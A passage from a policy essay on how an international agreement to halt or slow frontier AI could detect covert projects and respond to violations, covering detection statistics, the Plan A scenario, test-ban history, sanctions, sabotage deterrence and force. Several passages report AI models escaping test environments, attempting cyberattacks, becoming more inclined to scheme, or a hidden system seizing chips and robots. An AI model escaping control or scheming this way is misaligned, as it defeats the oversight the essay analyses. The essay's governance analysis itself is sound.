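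A ban would also deter people whom nobody monitors, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold improvement in algorithms would take 10 to 100 years instead of one. But a state-backed programme might keep the best researchers and pay them well, so progress could fall by much less than effort.

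### Defining forbidden research

Nobody has a workable definition of the research to ban. Scher leaves the question open, and the draft treaty would let the international office change the categories as the field changes. One of Barnett's 36 innovations, for example, is a technique used in DeepSeek-V3 that came from a 2014 paper about getting more speed out of graphics chips. The paper appeared years before anyone built a large language model, so an official reviewing it then would have had no reason to stop it.

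A broad definition of forbidden research would cover more of the dangerous work but also much ordinary computer science, while a narrow one would let a laboratory describe forbidden work as something else. Even honest researchers could not always tell in advance whether a project was forbidden, and some would avoid useful subjects to be safe.

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face First Amendment challenges. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether information about nuclear weapons can be legally secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

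Monitoring scientists is also easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government with a register of AI researchers, access to their work computers and the power to reject their papers could punish a critic by calling the critic's work dangerous. Judicial oversight and narrow questions would help in countries where judges are independent. Elsewhere, a treaty might give a repressive government new powers and an international excuse for using them. Whistleblower programmes are much harder to abuse in this way because they require little surveillance.

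### When AI systems do the research

Methods that rely on people become weaker if a project needs fewer people. Suppose automation cut a secret project from 500 people to 50. At the invented leak rate used earlier, one in a thousand per person per year, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 39% to 5%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns more generally that automated research could leave fewer people in control of AI development and reduce outside oversight.

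AI systems already do much of this work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August.

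*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model), and OpenAI says humans are "still central" to AI development. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

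These figures do not show how small a secret project could be, since both companies still employ many researchers. Even a fully automated project would need people to order it, build the data centre and repair the machines. Any of them might reveal the project, although a technician may not know what the chips are computing.

Automating research would make some checks easier. Inspectors can read everything an AI system writes without raising the same privacy concerns as reading everything a scientist writes. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could undo that training, but the engineers who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

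Research agents also need chips, so verification would shift from checking people back to checking hardware. This helps only partly, because a cluster too small to find can still run a large model for a few users, though running 30,000 agents at once would take far more chips.

Scher therefore suggests keeping AI systems from becoming able to do such research. An agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. Those rules would apply only to new models, so a government that expected a halt could copy an existing model's weights beforehand and run the model on hidden chips.

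## Weighing the evidence of a secret programme

Inspectors looking for a secret AI programme will rarely find proof. They are more likely to discover that a few chips are missing, get an odd heat reading or hear a rumour from a former employee, and in most years they will find nothing. How much any of this should worry a government depends on how often the same evidence would turn up if there were no programme.

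### Combining weak signals

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement. The government looks for such projects using three independent methods, say chip accounts, satellites and informants. Each year, each method has a 50% chance of detecting a real project and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. These figures are invented.

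If there is a project, the chance that all three methods stay silent for a year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If there is none, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. After a silent year, the chance of a project is therefore:

(0.10 × 0.125) / (0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.857) ≈ 1.6%

An alarm from one method, taken alone, raises the chance to only about 53%:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

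If the other two methods were also working and found nothing, the figure is much lower.

| Alarms in one year | Chance of a covert project |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| One, with the other two methods silent | 24% |
| Two, with the third silent | 85% |
| Three | 99% |

An analyst who reports the alarm but leaves out the two methods that raised no alarm more than doubles the apparent risk. It also makes sense to check a first alarm with a different method before accusing anyone, because false alarms would be common. An innocent country has a 14% chance of setting off at least one each year, so inspectors watching 20 innocent countries could expect almost three such cases a year.

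The answer also depends on the starting figure. A government that began at 1% would put the chance at 9% after a single alarm, while one that began at 30% would put it at 81%. Two governments can therefore calculate correctly from the same satellite image and still disagree.

The 1.6% figure assumes that the methods fail independently, which they often won't. A state that moved its project to a military base before the agreement began might defeat all three. Suppose 40% of violators hide their projects so well that the three methods produce only their usual false alarms, while each method has an 80% chance of detecting any other project. Each method still raises an alarm for half of all real projects. But one year without alarms lowers the chance of a project only to 4.3%, and after ten such years it is still 4.3%, because any project still undetected is almost certainly one of the well-hidden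 ones. If the methods failed independently, three years without alarms would lower the chance to 0.03%.

A fourth method therefore helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first three. If the building is underground, for example, an informant inside it might reveal much more than a second satellite would.

### Detection has to come early enough

Finding a project after it has succeeded is of little use. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that he considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

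In the example, the three independent methods together have an 87.5% chance of detecting a project within a year, or about 16% each month if the chance stays constant. If other countries need six months to agree on a response and carry it out, they have to detect the project at least six months before it reaches a dangerous capability to act in time.

| Time the project needs | Time left for useful detection | Chance of detection in time |
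|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 0% |
| 7 months | 1 month | 16% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 65% |
| 24 months | 18 months | 96% |

The same methods are therefore very good against a slow project but nearly useless against a fast one. Inspectors can improve the odds of catching a project in time by finding it sooner. An agreement can also help by slowing projects down, for instance by leaving fewer chips to hide or restricting research on better algorithms.

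Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection is a simplification. A project is probably easiest to notice while its owners are gathering chips and building the site. If they finish before the agreement starts, inspectors lose their best opportunity to find it.

### The secret Chinese programme in Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, includes a model of how long a covert project would need and how likely it would be to stay hidden. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Brendan Halstead led this part of the work.

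The planners assume that China is good at cheating and starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, and that the United States is good at enforcing the deal. Their 80% range for how much China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. They expect the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so that range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, they assume it hides about 500,000.

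That assumption is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Most of those chips probably went to commercial users who weren't hiding them from Chinese officials, and many will have worn out by 2029. But smuggling on that scale suggests that a government wanting half a million hidden chips could obtain them.

In Hamamoto's account, the search for hidden chips begins with declarations from companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. About 1% of the compute sold remains untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images help find half of this. To find the rest, the two governments offer money and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

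Later checks would make the project harder to run. Monitors would watch how people use the legal AI systems, so the project would struggle to use those systems for its own research without attracting attention. The planners also expect lie detectors that work on people, and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data. They are very confident that, with these tools, no covert project would remain by 2040. They think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without the tools, but are less sure.

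Lie detection is a weak point in the argument, because today's polygraphs are unreliable for screening. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, gives roughly a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time.

In the branch, China builds its project under a hydroelectric dam, with about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The planners treat compute as the main driver of progress. One reader calculated from the branch that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The legal AI industry would be far ahead by then. The scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents in the world by 2034, and the project's 500,000 would be less than a thousandth of 1% of that.

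To win, the project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that the strategy would not be worth trying. The planners put the chance that the deal itself will collapse or badly weaken much higher, at around 50%. Friedman cites their figure of 48% for the first ten years.

The longer a secret project takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it, even if their methods are mediocre. If they had only a 15% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 44% chance of staying hidden for five years, but only a 12% chance of staying hidden for 13. The model's reassuring result therefore depends heavily on the project being slow.

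The planners claim that a state could break a training limit and still be many years from superintelligence. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would complete 10^27 operations in about two months, so the project could quickly break every training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners, said that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones. Keeping pace matters if the danger is military defeat, but a project that is far behind could still cause a disaster if a badly controlled system escaped.

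### Objections to the model

Without a deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in early 2031, only about a year after the date the pause begins. The reader who worked out these dates was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A makes legal research public and the project can copy it.

One of the planners replied that the project has far less compute, and that Plan A limits what the project can copy by improving legal AI mainly with more chips rather than better algorithms. The strength of this reply depends on how much less compute slows research. If research speed is proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute needs 30 years to do one year's work. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, it needs about five and a half years and could finish by the mid-2030s. Nobody has measured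 this relationship well enough to rule out the shorter time.

Bayesian Investor makes a similar criticism, calling the planners' guesses about the necessary compute plausible but uncertain. Another reader worried about a completely different kind of AI, modelled on the brain. By one rough estimate the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, close to the speed of a single H100, so a project with 500,000 H100s might have more than enough compute. A planner answered that breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leading systems are historically rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to give the possibility a low probability, but that record comes from human researchers, and a project in the 2030s would also have AI researchers.

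A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might not need the covert project to succeed, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. This explains why China might sign a deal it disliked, but not why it would cheat, since the deal would slow the United States even if China obeyed it. China would have a better reason to cheat if it expected the deal to fail. The estimate of less than 10% applies only to a project that wins while the deal lasts. If the deal has about an even chance of collapsing, a secret team with several years of unpublished research might be valuable insurance, even though its chips would add almost nothing to China's legal supply.

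The planners also use the model to argue against a complete halt. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, Kokotajlo said that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring a large one under a halt. Under a halt, a covert project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient by 2040 while everyone else made no progress.

The critic he was answering was less worried. He thought governments that had agreed to a halt would probably fear AI too much to cheat, and he gave espionage a better than 70% chance of exposing a project. He also believed most AI chips fail after about five years, so the hidden cluster would shrink unless the state could replace them. He argued that Plan A is more vulnerable than a halt, because a secret system smarter than the legal ones could take over the enormous number of chips and robots the plan allows.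 Both arguments are reasonable, since a halt makes a small hidden project more powerful relative to everyone else and Plan A gives a successful one more chips and robots to seize.

The planners are much more worried about covert projects if the deal begins after AI has started to automate its own development, because a hidden team would then start with better tools and have less left to do. In their scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and they would prefer it to begin earlier.

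### Three inspections or seven

Even if everyone accepted that a covert project had a 10% chance of succeeding, they could still disagree about whether that was low enough to sign an agreement. A government that expects an uncontrolled race to end in catastrophe might gladly accept 10%, while one that expects to win the race might reject 1%. Whether verification is "adequate" is therefore a political judgement, although people usually argue about it in technical terms.

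The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 are the classic example. Seismometers could detect a fairly large underground explosion in the Soviet Union but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year, apparently believing from conversations with American officials that this would be enough. The United States was then asking for eight to ten, and in February 1963 came down to seven. Khrushchev thought the Americans had misled him and refused to go higher.

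Neither number had much of a scientific basis. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 70 doubtful events in a year were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 20% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. Seven is clearly better, but a government that rejected a 20% chance as hopeless would be unlikely to accept 42% as safe. Inspectors with good intelligence might need only one visit. The two sides had also not agreed how large an area each inspection would cover, which could matter more than the number of visits.

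The number of inspections mattered because Soviet leaders saw them as a cover for spying, while President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and some senators thought seven inspections were too few. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without visiting each other's territory, but underground testing continued.

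Nancy Gallagher's history *The Politics of Verification* (1999) treats disputes like this one as disagreements about whether an agreement is worth having. On that view, better instruments won't settle the argument, because opponents can ask for a higher standard each time the instruments improve. Daley likewise warns that opponents can use doubt to block an agreement. They can do this without defending an arms race, by repeatedly asking how anyone can be sure that nothing is hidden, because no inspection system can prove that.

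Some doubts raised for political reasons are also correct. In 1959 American scientists told Soviet negotiators that a cheating state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Opponents of a test ban welcomed the theory. Hans Bethe, who presented it, supported a ban and found the task embarrassing, but the physics was sound. One way to test such an objection is to ask what evidence would satisfy the people making it. They may be negotiating in good faith if they can name a detection rate or a number of inspections, but if they reject every figure, they probably object to the agreement itself.

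### Who judges an unclear finding

Each government could judge the evidence for itself, using its own secret intelligence, but others would have little reason to believe its conclusion. An international agency would be more credible, though governments may not want to share their best evidence with it.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report facts, and the agency's board of governments decides whether they amount to non-compliance. The inspectors reported Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2003, but the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. That delay gave diplomats time to negotiate, but an AI project with enough chips could complete a forbidden training run many times over in two years.

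Officials may also let small violations pass. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a critic of Plan A imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about its training data. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter and tell the American AI agency that the paper leaves too much out. The agency has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency has talked to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the method. Nobody starts a diplomatic fight, because nothing terrible has happened. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme.

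The story concerns open research, not a hidden data centre, but officials could easily treat weak signs of a covert project in the same way. Forgetting each case once it had gone quiet would be a mistake. In the example with three independent methods, one alarm in a single year means a 24% chance of a project. One alarm in each of two years raises the chance to 46%, and one in each of three years raises it to 70%. An agreement should therefore require inspectors to keep unresolved findings on record and assess them together.

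Before anyone is under suspicion, the parties could also agree on what counts as an alarm, how soon the suspected state must answer, and which second method inspectors will use to check. Technical staff could publish the facts and their estimate of the false-alarm rate by a fixed deadline, even if governments had not agreed on a verdict. This would make it harder for a government to change its standard of proof depending on who was accused, though politics would still affect the decision.

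### What a refusal should count for

A suspected state may refuse to let inspectors in. How suspicious this is depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose a guilty state refuses 80% of the time. If an innocent one refuses only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the state has a secret project from 24% to 55%. If the site is a military base, and an innocent state would refuse 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 29%.

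Iraq shows the danger of treating obstruction as strong evidence of a secret programme. It hindered weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe it still had them.

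An agreement can make a refusal of inspection more informative by giving innocent states fewer reasons to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. At a suspected AI site, the host might let inspectors measure the power supply and cooling without entering the computer hall. A state that rejected every alternative would look much more suspicious than one that rejected only a full search.

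In the Plan A scenario, according to a passage quoted by Bayesian Investor, governments can ask each other for proof of compliance once lie detectors work, and a cheating government has to find a reason to refuse. That would put great pressure on cheats, but also on honest officials who didn't want to be questioned about state secrets with a foreign lie detector. A refusal should count as little evidence of cheating until the detector's error rate is known and governments have agreed limits on the questions.

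### Testing what cheats could do

Much of the disagreement about covert projects comes from a lack of measurements, and governments could supply some by running a supervised test. A test of this kind informed the dispute over whether nuclear explosions could be muffled. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. The result confirmed the theory that a cavity could muffle an explosion and gave both sides a measurement to work from.

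An AI version could give one team 1,000 chips and a similar team 10,000, and compare how quickly each improved a model. The result would help show whether a project with a thirtieth of another's compute needs five years or thirty to do what the other does in one. Inspectors from both countries could supervise the teams and stop the work well before a model reached any dangerous capability.

However, such a project would do research that the strictest agreements forbid, and its methods could leak. A government could also use the test as cover for a real programme. The results might not hold for larger clusters or for a team with better ideas, and would go out of date as algorithms improved. The test would fit Plan A fairly easily, because supervised research remains legal under that plan. Under a halt, it would need an exemption that other members might reasonably distrust.

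Testing the inspectors is safer. A government could hide a few thousand chips doing harmless work on its territory and see whether foreign analysts found them, without telling the analysts where to look or how many sites there were. It could repeat this with sites of different sizes, some on military bases and some in ordinary factories. Governments would learn how often each method detects a hidden site, and whether the methods tend to miss the same sites.

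## Responding to a violation

Once governments agree that a state has broken a limit, they still have to make that state stop. They have many possible responses, but few would work quickly on a powerful country without risking war.

### From a question to an attack

The table lists the main responses from mild to severe. The deadlines in the first two rows come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other times are rough judgements.

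| Response | How fast it works | Who must agree | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Answer due in 5 days | The accuser alone | The violator uses the time to hide evidence |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of approval | The Executive Council, by consensus | Inspectors see unrelated secrets |
| Suspension of benefits, such as shared AI systems | Days to weeks | Whoever provides them | The violator has less reason to stay in the agreement |
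| Chip and trade cut-offs | Months to years, since existing chips keep working | Supplier countries | Retaliation |
| Financial and other sanctions | Months to years | Each government for itself, or the UN Security Council for all members | Civilians suffer while leaders hold out |
| Resuming one's own development | Months | The government that resumes | The race starts again |
| Sabotage | Weeks to months | The government that carries it out | Retaliation, perhaps against the wrong country |
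| Military force | Hours to days, if prepared | The attacker and any country whose bases it needs | War |

The draft allows five days, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and its drafters think even that may be too long. A violator with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in three days.

The draft lets officials watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before an inspection and search anyone who leaves. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing some 160 tonnes, so the owner could hardly remove them unnoticed. But the owner could, within minutes, erase the record of what the chips had computed. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

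If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The first two responses in the table need the violator's cooperation. The last three don't, but they do the most damage.

### Great powers, small states and companies

No court can compel a great power to obey. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China, Russia, Britain and France can also veto resolutions. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also sit on the council that judges violations.

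A small state has no veto on the Security Council and usually depends more on imports. But North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions the Council has imposed since its first nuclear test in 2006. Cutting off chips might work better, because a small state could not make advanced AI chips itself. A company is even easier to stop, because its own government can take it to court and send police to the data centre.

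### Threatening to throttle China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) proposes using economic pressure to get an initial agreement. It argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal has to bind both countries, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get it. Goldstein and Salib wrote the paper after several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

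The case for such a threat is that China could otherwise refuse a deal and use an American pause to catch up. If refusing meant losing access to chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power, China would fall further behind and might prefer a limit on both sides. The United States could also offer to ease the restrictions once China signed.

The same threat of a trade cut-off could discourage cheating later. In the earlier invented example, a state gained 50 if it cheated undetected and lost 10 if caught, so only a chance of detection above 83% would deter it. A cut-off that raised the loss to 50 would lower that threshold to 50%.

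The main objection is that China can retaliate. In April 2025 Donald Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and imposed triple-digit tariffs. The Japan Times (2025) reports that China then restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, and that three months later Trump allowed H20 sales again. In December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy, and that China didn't want the chips Washington was now offering.

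That last claim probably goes too far. Moonshot reportedly expects to slow down if it can no longer rent advanced chips abroad, so at least some Chinese developers still depend on those chips. But China's dependence should shrink as its own chip industry grows, so throttling is more useful for starting an agreement than for enforcing one over decades. China would also have to believe that the restrictions would end once it signed, and a government that signed only under pressure would still want to leave the agreement.

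However, China's power to retaliate could also help enforce limits. If the United States cheated, China could cut off minerals and magnets, so each side would have a penalty to use against the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. They expect rivals to see either outcome as a threat to their survival and to sabotage the project before it is finished.

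"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, by corrupting the training run, cutting off the electricity or bombing the data center. A government that expected such an attack would have little reason to race. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

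Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to keep the stand-off stable. States would agree on an escalation ladder, running from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. States would also build large data centres far from cities and keep large stocks of chips away from extremists, whom threats might not deter. Hendrycks and his co-authors call treaties with no force behind them "toothless", and suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

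Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has near-certain retaliation and a clear red line, because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has neither.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by one of its researchers, tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and the line must be clear and easy to monitor. The side making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must exceed the other government's gain from crossing the line, and that government must take harms and gains into account.

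Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be noticeable. The MIRI essay argues in reply that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Events since then support this objection. At Anthropic, thousands of AI agents already work on research alongside people, and it would be hard to say which day such a company crossed the line.

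Another weakness, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that rivals may be unable to see what they are supposed to deter. Inspections would help, but the MIRI essay argues that the case for getting them is circular. A state would need inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line, but it could get them only by threatening to attack over a line it couldn't yet monitor.

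Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can restart training from the last good checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games described in the essay, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other's AI projects and both kept going. If a project lost one month in every four to sabotage, four years of work would take five years and four months. The extra time would be valuable, but a government that expected the project to let it dominate the world might accept the delay.

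A state could move its project underground to protect it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that burying a very large data centre would add years and enormous cost, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Their argument is fairly convincing for the largest projects, but less so for a smaller one scattered over many ordinary buildings, because an attacker can't bomb sites it hasn't found.

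If sabotage can't stop a project, the states trying to stop it have to threaten targets unrelated to AI as well, which raises the danger of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions from MIRI, notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. It adds that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that governments may be too slow to prepare it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM. They think it could work only if the main powers already shared the beliefs behind it, and probably only for a time, but they point out that an open race would also raise the risk of war.

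In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, they say, it is better to agree on escalation ladders and safeguards first. This is a good argument for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the threats would stop anyone.

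It is also uncertain whether states would attack a rival's data centres or power supply. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the claim that they would as a forecast, and the MIRI essay asks why nobody has yet seen such threats or sabotage, beyond export controls. Perhaps leaders don't believe superintelligence is close, in which case the threats could appear suddenly once they do.

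The essay would put the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily than a model's abilities. People would then have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. Wagman suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing or AI systems taking over more AI research. Both sides would slow down when the signs appeared, before anyone had built a dangerous system. Either change would make MAIM look much more like a treaty.

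### Force as a last resort

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an early red line and says openly that states may use force to defend it. The drafters reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that some leaders might wrongly think it would benefit them and so ignore every milder penalty. Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated, but the drafters prefer to state it because a clear threat deters better and the treaty can then limit how members use force.

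Under the draft, a member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each attack and can act against a member that misused the right.

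These are sensible restrictions, but the review comes after the attack, and the attacker judges its own evidence. American officials were confident about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and were wrong. The legal basis is also disputed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The drafters argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. A treaty could record its members' consent to that, but not the consent of a country that never joined.

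The promise not to retaliate is probably the least reliable part, because a nuclear-armed government whose data centres had been attacked would be under great pressure to respond, whatever it had signed. Force is therefore a much more credible threat against a small state than against China or the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

### The strikes on Iran

Recent attacks on Iran's nuclear programme give some evidence that force can put equipment out of action quickly. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time.

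The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites also left inspectors knowing much less. The IAEA has had no access to those sites since, and in November 2026 it still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

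Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant access immediately. A month later the agency asked for "incremental steps", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" and say that nothing technical prevents a visit.

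Bombing an AI project would destroy the chips in a known building, but the government might already have moved some elsewhere, and it could have copied the model onto a portable drive. A strike might set a country back for longer if it depended on foreign suppliers, because it would struggle to replace thousands of chips.

The strikes on Iran may also lead other governments to hide more, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Under an AI agreement, a list of declared data centres would also be a list of targets, so a government that feared an attack would have a reason to leave some off. Iran is only one case, though. Its attackers had many disputes with it besides uranium, and it is far weaker than they are. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would invite equally damaging retaliation.

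### Removing the profit in advance

An agreement would depend less on punishment if a state lost the use of most of its chips as soon as it broke the rules. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to arrange this, though not in their main text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or each side could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if that side left the agreement.

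The switches and approvals would act within minutes and hurt nobody. But a state that controlled the building that housed them could try to disable them beforehand, and a hacker who took control of them could wreck an industry. Data centres abroad are harder to tamper with secretly, but they require a host country that both sides trust and that is willing to become a target.

Putting new chips where a rival could reach them would be easier than moving old ones. If a country's stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and every new chip went somewhere its rival could reach, the chips out of reach would fall to 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. A government that broke the agreement would keep only the chips out of reach. This approach suits Plan A, which lets computing power grow, better than it suits a halt, where a country could exceed the much lower limit with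 its old chips alone.

The strongest objection, which Friedman made to Plan A, is that in a crisis each side might attack first for fear of losing its own chips. Slower penalties would reduce that danger. For example, a switch could turn chips off for a month instead of destroying them, and a host country could cut the power before anyone used explosives. Suppliers could also deliver new chips in small batches, each conditional on a clean inspection, so a violator would lose future deliveries without anyone having to attack.

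Penalties can also be designed to get around a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any major participant that alleged a serious breach start a 30-day countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to suspend chip deliveries.

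### Leaving an agreement lawfully

A state that can leave a treaty at short notice can avoid most of these penalties. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and the member decides for itself whether they do.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets states withdraw but requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, while inspectors watch. If it later tries to build superintelligence, members may still use force against it.

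The notice period for withdrawal is useful only if inspections continue throughout it. Otherwise, a government could give a year's notice, expel the inspectors on the first day, and finish a forbidden training run within weeks. Withdrawal also should not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier violations. The general law of treaties already preserves obligations that arose before a state withdrew.

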